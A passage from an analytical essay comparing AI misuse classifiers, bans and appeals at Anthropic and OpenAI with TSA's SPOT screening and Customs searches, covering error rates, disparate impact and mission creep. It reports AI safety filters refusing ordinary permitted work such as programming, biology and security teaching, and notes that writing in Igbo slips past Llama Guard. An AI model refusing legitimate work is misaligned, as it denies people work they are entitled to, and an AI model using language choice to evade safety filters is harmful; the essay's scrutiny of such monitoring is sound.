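Later updates reduced the problem, but Anthropic mostly reported the improvements in relative terms. In September, the company said some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says its cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. A 60 percent drop could mean going from 10 false alarms in 100 sessions to 4, or from 10 in 10,000 to 4.

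Anthropic's definition of a false positive is also narrower than most users would expect. It counts a flag as false only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of request. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. Blocking an honest tester therefore doesn't count as a false positive, and a classifier could have a false positive rate of zero while blocking every honest professional in a field.

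The company also blocks some requests that it considers probably fine. It calls these the "safety margin," and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin is a policy choice, like a strict polygraph threshold, so a high false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is poor at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Users may not report some errors because they cannot see them. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on helping people develop advanced language models, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Users could not see when the restriction applied, so a researcher who got a worse answer because of it would probably have blamed the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later made the restriction visible and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff."

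### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. The table combines Anthropic's reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
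| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The last figure gives an error rate of about 11 percent only for bans that people appealed, and about 96 percent of bans in that half-year drew no appeal. Suppose the reviewers judged every appeal correctly. If none of the other bans was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4 percent of the accounts it banned. If the other bans were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million.

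The true error rate could be near either end of this range. Someone who opens thousands of accounts with a script has little reason to appeal when one closes, which suggests that people who appeal are more often innocent than those who don't. But an innocent user may also give up, switch to a competitor or open another account.

The reviewers' accuracy matters as much, because the 10.6 percent reversal rate in the table is consistent with very different shares of wrongful bans. If reviewers reversed only 40 percent of wrongful bans and no rightful ones, about 26 percent of the appealed bans would have been wrong. If they reversed every wrongful ban, plus 5 percent of rightful ones out of leniency, the figure would be about 6 percent.

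Many of the bans may also not have involved a misuse classifier. Anthropic can close an account for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. A wrongful ban for location might come from a mistake about where someone is. The totals don't separate bans by reason, so we can't use them to measure the accuracy of any one detection method.

The two 2025 reports covering the earliest periods mention only usage policy violations, while the two from 2026 also list the terms of service and unsupported regions as grounds, so the rows may not be comparable. But a change in what Anthropic counts would not by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million, because the report for late 2025 already listed the extra grounds.

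Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals rose about 25-fold, and an auditor should ask why. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, become more lenient on appeal, or started banning a different kind of account. The published totals are consistent with all three explanations.

### Complaints about overblocking

Users' complaints give some idea of which harmless work triggers classifiers. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, developers complained that its new filter blocked ordinary requests. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarizes reporting by the technology news site The Register. In April, users filed more than 30 reports on the software site GitHub about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They said that routine programming, computational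 biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity had triggered the filter. One report described a refusal to process prompts in Russian. Regularly refusing Russian prompts would burden Russian speakers more than other users, but a single report can't establish that this happened.

The company behind Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose among AI models, had similar complaints. On its forum, a reply to a post titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* said that Anthropic's filters had become stricter and were producing "a lot of false positives on legit code." The person replying had presumably seen more cases than any one user, but gave no count.

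An OpenAI user described an automated warning for "cyber abuse" in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on the company's developer forum. The user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help build a tool for exporting customer records from the user's own software. Codex wrote the code, and the warning arrived about a day later. OpenAI rejected an appeal without saying which prompt had triggered the warning or which rule it had broken. The user kept the account but did not know what to avoid next time. The post also mentions other developers who believed OpenAI had wrongly flagged ordinary work.

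These thirty reports don't measure how often the filters were wrong. Thirty is very few for a widely used tool, but most people who run into a mistaken block never report it. The reports also give only the users' side. Some users may have left out a detail that would justify the flag, and someone who was misusing the tool could write the same complaint. The reports are most useful as a source of test cases. If a developer says that a filter blocks ordinary export tools, the company can run a few hundred such requests through it and count how many it blocks.

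### Is text better evidence than demeanor?

A defender of AI monitoring might object to the comparison with SPOT because AI companies have advantages that TSA's 2011 study lacked. Asking for working ransomware breaks a rule, unlike avoiding eye contact at an airport, and the company has the request in writing. The company can also rerun its classifier on labeled conversations after any change, and it can hide the classifier's verdicts from the people who do the labeling.

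AI misuse classifiers are easier to test than behavioral screening. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, it could retrain the classifier and check what the new version caught before releasing it, whereas TSA could not test a new checklist on past passengers. Disagreements between reviewers are also easier to investigate when everyone can read the same conversation.

Blinding is a smaller difference between the two cases than it seems, because TSA could have blinded its study too. AI companies can blind their tests more easily, but outsiders benefit only if the companies run such tests and publish the results. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's in-house monitors, so they could not include them in their comparison.

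The labels in a blinded test can also be wrong. In Reflection AI's experiment, the same kind of automated judge labeled both the training and test examples, so the monitor's high score mainly shows that it learned to match that judge's labels. If the judge consistently labeled some harmless security task as an attack, the monitor could learn the same error, and the test would score it as correct.

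Better labels would not solve the problem of dual-use requests, which can serve honest or harmful purposes. Breaking into a computer network can be a crime or legitimate security work, depending on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization," as Anthropic puts it. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. Anthropic also points to captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

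Suppose 99 honest security testers and one criminal send exactly the same request. A classifier that reads only the request must treat all 100 alike. It can flag everyone and be wrong about 99 of them, or flag no one and miss the criminal. Reading the request more accurately would not help, so the company needs other evidence, such as proof of the user's identity or a record of the account's other activity. Anthropic has blocked the riskiest dual-use requests from the public and given vetted organizations wider access.

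Written messages are much better evidence of rule-breaking than of intent. A company that reads a violent message knows exactly what the user typed, whereas a SPOT officer might have misjudged a facial expression. But the company, like the officer, still has to infer whether the person plans to do harm.

Test results may also not hold for live traffic. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, which a reviewer would find hardest. Reflection AI's monitor did worse on deployment records than on synthetic ones, even though its training included both. The company also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the monitor cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.3 percent to 0.6 percent. But replaying recorded attacks doesn't test what happens when an attacker on a live system notices what gets blocked and tries something else.

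A well-tested classifier can identify forbidden content far more reliably than SPOT officers could identify dangerous passengers, so SPOT's failure is not a reason to dismiss misuse classifiers. The comparison is much closer when a company uses flags to judge what someone is planning. None of the tests described here checked whether flagged users went on to hurt anyone, so even a very low error rate would not show that flags can identify people who are planning harm.

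## Does screening fall more heavily on some groups?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless users overall might flag 10 percent of the harmless users in one small group. Sometimes the cause is profiling, in which someone picks people out by race, religion or a similar trait. But an officer or a classifier may also treat a habit that is common and innocent in one group as suspicious. Disparate impact is a heavier burden on one group than on another, whether or not anyone intends it.

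Auditors of TSA's SPOT program heard repeated allegations of profiling. They could neither confirm nor dismiss most of the allegations, largely because TSA had not recorded whom its officers referred.

### Profiling allegations at three airports

SPOT's procedures required officers to disregard race, color, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability. GAO describes investigations at three airports where officers had allegedly broken this rule.

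Two behavior detection managers from Boston investigated allegations of profiling at Newark for TSA. They concluded in January 2010 that some profiling had taken place, on a limited scale, at the direction of one manager who had also made racial comments. TSA fired that manager. The investigators found no evidence for a related allegation that managers had set quotas for referrals.

In 2011, TSA's Office of Inspection found nothing to support the allegations at Honolulu, but it reviewed only equal employment complaints. Employees file those about their own treatment at work, so they are poor evidence of how officers treated passengers.

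In 2012, officers at Boston's airport complained, some of them in writing, that colleagues were choosing passengers by ethnic or racial appearance. DHS OIG investigated, and DHS later told GAO that the allegations could not be substantiated. GAO pointed out, however, that the investigators had found evidence of "appearance profiling." They found no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers "in order to meet production quotas," but that is only one possible motive.

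GAO also asked 25 randomly selected officers at four airports whether they had seen colleagues refer passengers because of race, national origin or appearance. Twenty said they had not. Five, including at least one at each airport, said profiling was going on at their airport. Seven more officers contacted GAO on their own to report profiling. GAO did not verify any of these accounts.

The five officers' accounts are better evidence than those of the seven who approached the auditors, because people who approach an auditor usually have a complaint. Twenty-five officers are too few to show how common profiling was. But if the five were right, the problem was not confined to one airport with a bad manager.

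Referral records might have shown whether screening fell more heavily on some groups, but the SPOT database had no field for race or sex. GAO tried using arrest records from a second database that had a field for race, but the two databases shared no identification number, and staff had recorded race inconsistently in the cases GAO could match. GAO therefore could not compare referral rates by passengers' race, though it could compare them by officers' race, which was in TSA's personnel files.

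To detect a disparity, TSA would have needed data on the race of travelers at each airport as well as the race of those it referred. If 30 percent of referred passengers were Black, that would suggest a disparity at an airport where 10 percent of travelers were Black, but not at one where 30 percent were. In March 2013, TSA said it was planning a pilot at about five airports that would cover both referred passengers and the flying public. It later collected demographic data on a sample of referrals from fiscal years 2014 through 2017. GAO reported in 2022 that TSA had never analyzed the data to assess the program. Officials said this was because the separate behavior detection program had ended in 2017 and the data would have supported only limited analysis.

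### A comparison matched on appearance

The small 2010 study of another country's program, which GAO reviewed for its 2013 audit, came closer to testing whether officers were responding to behavior. In its first phase, airport security officials were more likely to question passengers picked for their behavior than passengers picked at random. Because the two groups also differed in their physical attributes, the researchers ran a second phase with comparison passengers matched on those attributes, and the difference in questioning disappeared.

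Suppose security officials question 20 of every 100 passengers picked for their behavior, 5 of every 100 picked at random, and 20 of every 100 who merely look like the first group. Appearance alone would be enough to explain the higher rate, and the officers' observations of behavior would have added nothing. The researchers attributed the first result mostly to profiling for this reason.

The second phase had so few passengers that it could have missed a modest real difference. The outcome was also another decision by security staff, who may have shared the officers' prejudices. The study therefore can't show whether either group contained more dangerous people.

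It does expose a gap in DHS's 2011 study, which compared SPOT with random selection but did not match passengers on appearance. If officers had chosen people partly by appearance, that comparison would not have shown it. An AI company could do the equivalent of the second phase by comparing flagged users with unflagged ones who write in the same dialect about the same subjects.

### GAO's later reports on TSA

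In 2019, GAO found that none of the seven checklists TSA supervisors used to oversee behavior detection included a check for profiling. TSA revised its checklists that October, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. As of GAO's 2022 report, supervisors using the new checklist had found no violations.

They had far fewer referrals to check by then. Officers made 13,187 in 2016 but only 506 in 2018, after the separate program ended. A checklist is also a weak way to detect profiling. An officer who refers every fidgeting Black passenger and half of the fidgeting white ones can justify each referral by citing the fidgeting. The officer is unfair in letting the other white passengers pass, and a supervisor would have to watch a great many passengers to notice.

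Complaints also provide imperfect evidence. TSA received about 3,700 civil rights complaints about checkpoint screening between October 2015 and February 2018, but about half lacked the details needed for a review. The responsible office reviewed 2,059 complaints, including some from elsewhere in TSA, and found signs of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066. These complaints weren't specific to behavior detection, and they can't show how often discrimination occurs, since advocacy groups told GAO that passengers often didn't know how to complain.

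The 2022 report covered checkpoint screening more broadly, including body scanners. Officers at all four airports GAO visited said the scanners often raised alarms on transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. The scanner applies the same algorithm to everyone, so this would be disparate impact even if no officer profiled anyone.

Behavioral indicators can also fall more heavily on some groups. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told GAO that most Sikhs come from South Asian cultures in which people avoid eye contact with security officials out of respect. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network said that autistic passengers may regularly fidget and avoid eye contact. Both concerns are plausible, but nobody had measured how often such passengers were referred.

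TSA officials said they did not collect more data because of cost, privacy and doubts about data reliability, but officials at two of the airports thought some of it would be feasible to collect. GAO recommended that TSA collect more data on referrals, assess whether screening complied with its own rules against discrimination, tell passengers how to complain, and analyze complaints better. DHS agreed with all four recommendations.

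By October 2023, GAO had closed only the recommendation about telling passengers how to complain. TSA had installed new scanner software at about 340 airports and reported that 27 percent of passengers at selected airports got a pat-down with the updated machines, compared with 52 percent the year before. That is a large improvement overall, but it doesn't show whether the gap between groups narrowed.

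In August 2026, GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* listed 10 open recommendations to the agency, none from the 2019 or 2022 reports on discrimination. GAO has therefore presumably closed the other three. The list doesn't include the reasons, and GAO sometimes closes recommendations that an agency has not carried out.

### Customs searches by race and sex

The US Customs Service, which searched arriving international passengers for drugs and other contraband, did record the race and sex of the people it searched. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) analyzed about 102,000 personal searches from fiscal years 1997 and 1998. About 95 percent went no further than a pat-down, 4 percent were strip searches and 1 percent were x-rays for contraband inside the body. Inspectors found something in 3 percent of the pat-downs, 23 percent of the strip searches and 31 percent of the x-rays.

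The table shows GAO's estimates for US citizens in fiscal year 1998. Each number is a group's likelihood relative to white passengers of the same sex, so 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Getting an x-ray after a pat-down | Contraband found by x-ray | Getting a strip search after a pat-down | Contraband found by strip search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 8.65 | 0.48 | 1.73 | 1.42 |
| Black men | 8.65 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
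| Hispanic women | 3.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.35 |
| Hispanic men | 3.71 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 2.35 |

The x-ray figures for Black women are the most troubling. GAO reported that Customs was nearly nine times as likely to x-ray Black women as white women, but less than half as likely to find contraband when it did. GAO's numbers appear to be odds, not percentages. If so, x-rays found contraband in about 22 percent of the Black women and 37 percent of the white women.

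Strip searches of men show the opposite pattern. Inspectors strip-searched Black men less often than white men but found contraband much more often when they did. Taken alone, that would suggest that inspectors needed less evidence to strip-search a white man.

GAO had no data on the race of the roughly 140 million arriving passengers who weren't searched, so it could study what happened after a pat-down but not who was chosen for one. Customs' database also left out each flight's origin. Customs accepted GAO's statistics but reasonably said that factors such as the country of departure might influence a search. Arrival from a drug-source country was one of the most common reasons in a sample of search reports, and it might explain part of the gap in x-rays. But the low find rate among Black women suggests that inspectors gave too much weight to the flight or to something else about these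 women.

### Fewer searches after the Customs reforms

In 1999, Customs began requiring a supervisor's approval for most pat-downs and a port director's approval for any search at a medical facility. It also replaced a list of 43 suspicious signs with six broader categories. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) gives figures for commercial air passengers.

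| | Fiscal year 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched | 23,108 | 9,013 |
| Searches that found a violation | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Seizures of cocaine, heroin or ecstasy | 514 | 645 |
| Black passengers searched | 4,256 | 2,441 |
| White passengers searched | 7,244 | 2,835 |

Customs searched 61 percent fewer people but still found about 1,300 violations each year. In the first half of fiscal year 2001, the share of searches that found a violation rose again, to 17.3 percent. Many of the earlier searches apparently achieved little, and needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged inspectors from making more like them.

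The evidence for the reforms is encouraging but not conclusive. The inspector general did not verify Customs' figures, and there was no comparison group of airports that kept the old rules. Smuggling may also have changed between the two years.

The reforms reduced searches of passengers of every race, but not equally. Searches of white passengers fell by 61 percent and searches of Black passengers by 43 percent. The Black share of all searches rose from 18 percent in 1999 to 27 percent in 2000 and 32 percent in the first eight months of fiscal year 2001. The 1999 figure is uncertain because 2,666 passengers' race went unreported that year. Even if all of them were Black, the share would have been 30 percent, still below the 2001 figure.

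The share may have risen because inspectors cut the most wasteful searches and more of those were of white passengers, so the rise does not prove that inspectors became less fair. The Treasury Office of Inspector General considered the new policies reasonable, but said Customs could not statistically verify that it selected people without regard to race until it had data on all arrivals. Customs was working with the immigration service on a way to collect that data voluntarily.

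GAO recommended that Customs compare the characteristics of the people it searched with what it found, and use the results to improve its criteria. Customs already had the records to do this. It agreed with the recommendation but relied on closer supervision instead, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### Three tests that can disagree

Auditors can look for a disparity by comparing at least three rates across groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that a method flags. The false positive rate is the share of a group's harmless members that it flags. The find rate, which is the precision for one group, is the share of its flagged members who turn out to be what the screeners were looking for.

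The next table applies all three to an invented classifier that screens two groups of 100,000 people. It catches 90 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real threats flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless people flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Selection rate | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
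| Find rate | 48% | 8% |

Group A could complain that the classifier flags its members more often, and Group B that nearly all of its flags are wrong, even though a harmless person is equally likely to be flagged in either group. These three measures give different results because the groups have different base rates. As long as the base rates differ and the classifier ever flags a harmless person, no threshold can make all three measures equal across the groups.

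Selection rates are the easiest measure to understand, but they depend on comparing the people selected with the right population. GAO compared x-ray rates only among passengers who had already been patted down. If inspectors had patted down Black women on weaker evidence than white women, the comparison would not have included that part of the burden.

Find rates are easy to calculate because an agency needs records only on the people it searched. A low find rate may mean that screeners accepted weaker evidence against a group, which is a natural reading of the x-ray results for Black women, but it can also come from a lower base rate under the same standard, as with Group B. Combining data from different places can also make find rates misleading. In fiscal year 2000, Customs found violations in 51.7 percent of searches in Miami and 2.7 percent in San Francisco. A group that mostly landed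 in San Francisco would have a low national find rate even if inspectors at each airport treated everyone alike.

False positive rates come closest to measuring the burden on innocent people. When threats are rare, nearly everyone in each group is harmless, so an auditor can estimate these rates from just the size of each group and its number of mistaken flags. GAO's figures imply that, among women who had been patted down, Black women were roughly 11 times as likely as white women to get an x-ray that found nothing.

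This test is weak because it relies on reviewers to decide which flags were mistaken. Suppose a filter flags 50 of 1,000 harmless messages written in a dialect, and the reviewers misread the dialect too and uphold 30 of those flags. The true false positive rate is 5 percent, but the company would calculate about 2 percent. Reviewers who know the dialect would produce a more accurate estimate.

### Dialects and languages in AI safety filters

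*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) summarizes older research that found this kind of bias in filters for hate speech and toxic comments. Sap et al. and Davidson et al. showed that such filters often mistook African American English or reclaimed slurs for hate speech. Dixon et al. and Borkan et al. found that harmless mentions of words such as "gay," "Muslim" and "Jewish" raised false positive rates.

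A likely reason is that these words appear in a lot of abuse. A filter trained on abusive posts can learn to treat the words as warning signs and then flag someone who is only describing their own life. Earlier remedies mostly retrained the filter or changed its training data. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* instead adds explicit exceptions for harmless cases, with limits on when each applies. Such exceptions are easier to inspect, but someone has to discover a mistake before they can write an exception for it.

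Testing a filter with statements such as "I am Black" would not reveal a bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) separates what users state about themselves from how they write. It cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested race. It also cites evidence that harmful-content detectors flag African American English disproportionately, even when the text never mentions race.

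Part of the cause may be how developers select training data for language models. According to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets, and the filters that clean those datasets remove it disproportionately. A classifier built on such a model has had few examples from which to learn what is ordinary in the dialect.

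Filters can also miss more of one group's harmful requests. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran 669,280 requests for misinformation in many languages through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. The newest version tested, Llama Guard 3, flagged fewer than 10 percent of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30 to 50 percent in other languages. The researchers considered every request harmful, so the lower rate in Igbo means that the filter missed more harmful requests.

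A filter that misses misinformation in Igbo protects Igbo speakers less well, and anyone who wanted to get around it could write in Igbo. A company that looked only at selection rates might mistake this for lenient treatment of Igbo speakers. The result doesn't show how often Llama Guard flags harmless Igbo messages, but a classifier that understands a language poorly could easily flag harmless messages as well as miss harmful ones.

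These studies cover hate speech and misinformation, not hacking, weapons or planned violence, so none measures group differences in the monitoring that could get a user banned or reported. There is still reason to expect such differences. Waibl and colleagues found that many specialized misuse detectors wrongly flagged harmless requests in unusual forms. People writing in a dialect or a second language may also phrase things in ways that were rare in the training data. A developer could test for group differences with a few thousand harmless requests.

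### Security researchers and biologists

Occupation can matter as much as language. Claude Fable 5's original biology safeguards, for example, would have affected biologists far more than accountants.

An overall error rate hides this kind of burden. Suppose 1 percent of a company's users are security testers, and its classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of them but only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is only about 0.3 percent, but the security testers get two-thirds of the false flags.

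A user's race or religion is not evidence that a request is dangerous, but a request for a working exploit is riskier than a request for a cover letter, whoever sends it. Some extra obstacles for security testers and virologists may therefore be justified, though they are harder to defend when an honest professional has no way to get past them.

Programs that give verified professionals wider access are one answer, but they could create a new disparity. A researcher at a famous university can probably prove who they are more easily than a freelancer, a student or someone at a small institute abroad. Yet scientists in countries where a dangerous virus is circulating have an especially good reason to ask about it. A company could check for such a disparity by comparing approval rates and waiting times for applicants from different countries and types of employer.

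None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI described here compares errors in misuse screening by users' language, dialect, nationality or occupation, though the companies may have such comparisons internally. Anthropic's estimate of how much its retrained biology classifier reduced fallbacks comes closest, but it concerns a subject, not a group of people, so biologists and curious teenagers could have very different experiences.

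### Measuring disparities without collecting everyone's identity

AI companies have a stronger privacy argument than TSA did against collecting data on race or religion. An officer can usually see something of a passenger's appearance, but an AI company may not know a user's race or religion. Asking every user would create a sensitive database that hackers could steal, governments could demand and employees could misuse. Guessing people's race from their writing would be intrusive too, and often wrong.

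But a company can learn a good deal without knowing its users' identities. It can write the same harmless request in several dialects and languages, or change only what the user says about themselves, and see which versions its classifier flags. The main difficulty is making sure the versions mean the same thing, which requires fluent speakers. Invented requests may also miss what people in a group actually write about.

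To compare languages, the company can use real conversations, because the language is visible in the text. It could sample flagged and unflagged conversations in each major language and have native speakers label them without seeing the classifier's decision. Reading private conversations intrudes on users' privacy, so the company should keep the sample small and restrict who sees it.

For traits that don't appear in the text, it could run a voluntary survey that hides individual answers. In one version, known as randomized response, each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether they belong to a certain group. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but if *y* is the share of people who answer "yes," the group's estimated share of the people surveyed is:

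2*y* − 0.5

Suppose the company surveys a random sample of all users and a sample of users whose flags reviewers dismissed. If 30 percent of the first sample and 35 percent of the second answer "yes," the group makes up about 10 percent of all users but 20 percent of wrongly flagged ones. Its members are therefore 2.25 times as likely as other users to get a false flag.

The coin flips make the estimates less precise, so the company needs more respondents than it would for a direct question. People who distrust the company may also decline to answer, and they may be more common in the groups it flags most. More of them might take part if an outside organization ran the survey and published only totals.

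These methods work best for common decisions, such as blocked answers. OpenAI's roughly 200 police referrals in a quarter would be too few to compare across dozens of languages or small religious groups. For decisions that rare, the company could remove clues to the person's identity from each case and ask independent reviewers whether they would have made the same decision.

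## Do monitoring programs expand beyond their first purpose?

A test of a screening method covers one use of it. If the people running a program start looking for something else, or respond to a flag more harshly, the old results may no longer apply. Mission creep, the spread of a program to new purposes, places or consequences, can therefore leave a program operating in ways no one has tested, and it also raises civil liberties concerns.

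Each kind of expansion weakens the evidence differently. New targets, such as drug smugglers instead of terrorists, may behave differently and have a different base rate. In a new place, such as a train station instead of an airport, officers may misjudge what is normal. Evidence that justifies blocking an answer may be too weak to justify a new consequence, such as a police report.

### What SPOT's searches led to

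Because TSA had no good measure of whether SPOT found potential attackers, it tracked the program's work partly by counting police calls and arrests.

GAO counted about 61,000 SPOT referrals at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Officers called the police on roughly 8,700 of these passengers, or 14 percent. The police arrested 365 people, which is 4 percent of those they were called about and 0.6 percent of everyone referred, or one arrest for about every 167 people searched.

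TSA's database listed six reasons for arrest: fraudulent documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other." None was specific to terrorism. GAO did not report how many arrests fell under each heading because TSA's audit of the database had found problems with the arrest data. We can't tell how many of the 365 arrests were for forged passports, which matter for aviation security, and how many were for warrants over missed court dates.

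In February 2013, TSA officials told GAO that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to look for possible ties to terrorism, but TSA could not document that number. The air marshals didn't necessarily record why they forwarded a case, so some of these may have concerned drugs.

TSA gave GAO, as examples, three reports from 2011 about passengers carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. Police questioned the passengers and let them fly, and the reports went to a federal center that investigates cash smuggling. US law requires travelers to declare only amounts above $10,000, so the passengers may not have broken any rule. The air marshals reasoned that finding cash could be a first step toward disrupting terrorist funding or some other crime. But that reasoning applies to almost any large sum, and TSA rarely, if ever, learned how such investigations ended.

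### Is catching other offenders a benefit?

A defender of SPOT could say that an officer who finds a fugitive or a drug courier has done something useful. The officers were at the checkpoint anyway, so these arrests required few extra resources. And nobody would want an officer to ignore a forged passport just because its owner was not a terrorist.

This is a good argument for acting on what officers happen to find, but a weak one for running the program. TSA spent about $398 million on SPOT in those two years. GAO's arrest count covers only 49 of the 176 SPOT airports, but those 49 had most of the officers. Even if there were as many arrests in total at the other 127 airports, TSA would have spent about $545,000 per arrest. That could be worthwhile if the program also prevented attacks, but it is extremely expensive as a way of catching fugitives and drug couriers.

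SPOT is also an odd way to find air travelers with outstanding warrants, since the government could check passengers' names against warrant records instead. Congress could then debate whether people should have to pass a warrant check to fly, whereas SPOT produced some of the same arrests without that debate.

The defense also leaves out the passengers whom the police did not arrest. At 13 minutes each, they spent about 13,000 hours in referral screening. That is a small burden per person, but officers also called the police about some 8,300 of them. Whenever the police became involved, even if no arrest followed, officers had to file a report in a law enforcement database, where other agencies could see it. The report could include the passenger's name, home address, employer, Social Security number and tattoos.

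Once arrests count as success, staff also have a reason to look for problems that are easier to find than terrorism, such as a missing visa stamp. At Newark, the manager whom TSA later fired had told officers to look for passports without valid visas or entry stamps, and to refer those passengers or report them directly to the police or customs officers. TSA's investigators noted that SPOT had never used these criteria. Most of the officers there worried that their managers cared only about raising the number of referrals and police calls.

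In August 2012, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered TSA to tell supervisors that an officer's appraisal should not depend on how many referrals the officer made or how many led to arrests. This removed one incentive to change targets, but TSA still had no better measure to replace those counts.

### From checkpoints to patrols and plain clothes

TSA also used behavior detection officers outside airports. Its Visible Intermodal Prevention and Response program runs unpredictable, conspicuous patrols with local police, and some of these patrols included the officers. An officer used to airport lines would have had to learn what was normal in each new place. In its 2012 plan for measuring SPOT, TSA said it lacked the data to assess the officers' value to these patrols.

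In a December 2012 analysis, TSA called for 584 more officers at smaller airports, costing about $42 million a year. It reasoned that they could make up for gaps in physical screening with equipment such as metal detectors and body scanners. But TSA had never compared the officers' effectiveness with that of the equipment. In its next budget request, it asked for only 72 more.

In Orlando, plainclothes air marshals practiced behavior detection throughout the airport on days when they were not flying. In 2018, three former air marshals told a reporter that, during exercises in 2007 and 2008, the manager of the airport's SPOT team had told them to target African Americans because "they're the ones who have warrants." They said the aim was to file more reports and run more warrant checks to show the program's value.

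DHS OIG (2019) could not corroborate this. Investigators interviewed 16 other air marshals and 11 former SPOT officers from Orlando, and none had heard such an instruction. The investigators found no earlier complaint about it, and one of the accusers had recently fallen out with the manager. The air marshals filed most of their reports in a different computer system from the one SPOT officers used, so it is unclear how those reports would have improved SPOT's numbers.

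The Orlando case is therefore poor evidence that anyone used warrant checks to promote SPOT. But six of the 11 former SPOT officers recalled concerns about profiling by other staff. Two of them described intense pressure to refer more travelers to demonstrate the program's performance, much as officers at Newark had.

SPOT eventually shrank. After critical audits and other objections, TSA moved the officers to other jobs, and behavior detection referrals fell by more than 95 percent between fiscal years 2012 and 2018. So a program that has expanded can be cut back, although here it took about a decade.

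### How OpenAI's monitoring has widened

OpenAI has widened its monitoring much faster than TSA widened SPOT. The table lists the main changes that concern violence and distress.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI says it may report imminent threats against others to the police, but not users at risk of harming themselves |
| Fall 2025 | Parents with linked accounts can get an alert if their teenager shows signs of acute distress |
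| By February 2026 | OpenAI relaxes its criteria for police reports |
| July 2026 | Parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI bans their teenager over violence |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces plans for parent alerts about eating disorders |
| October 2026 | OpenAI says ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that it may pause an account after several |

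OpenAI also looks in more places. In April 2026, it said it had improved how ChatGPT recognizes warning signs that build up over a long conversation. It also tries to detect banned users who open new accounts. Anthropic made a similar move in June when it introduced its 30-day storage rule.

Some of OpenAI's new restrictions require no judgment about the user. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even those who have shown no sign of violent intent. These rules will annoy some historians and curious teenagers, but OpenAI can apply them without accusing anyone.

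Ending a chat because someone seems to be "fixating" on violence is different, because it depends on a judgment about that person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably" when it announced this feature. That uncertainty may be acceptable for ending a chat, which does little harm, but it is less acceptable if several ended chats, perhaps all about the same horror story, lead to a paused account and then a message to the user's parents.

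### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

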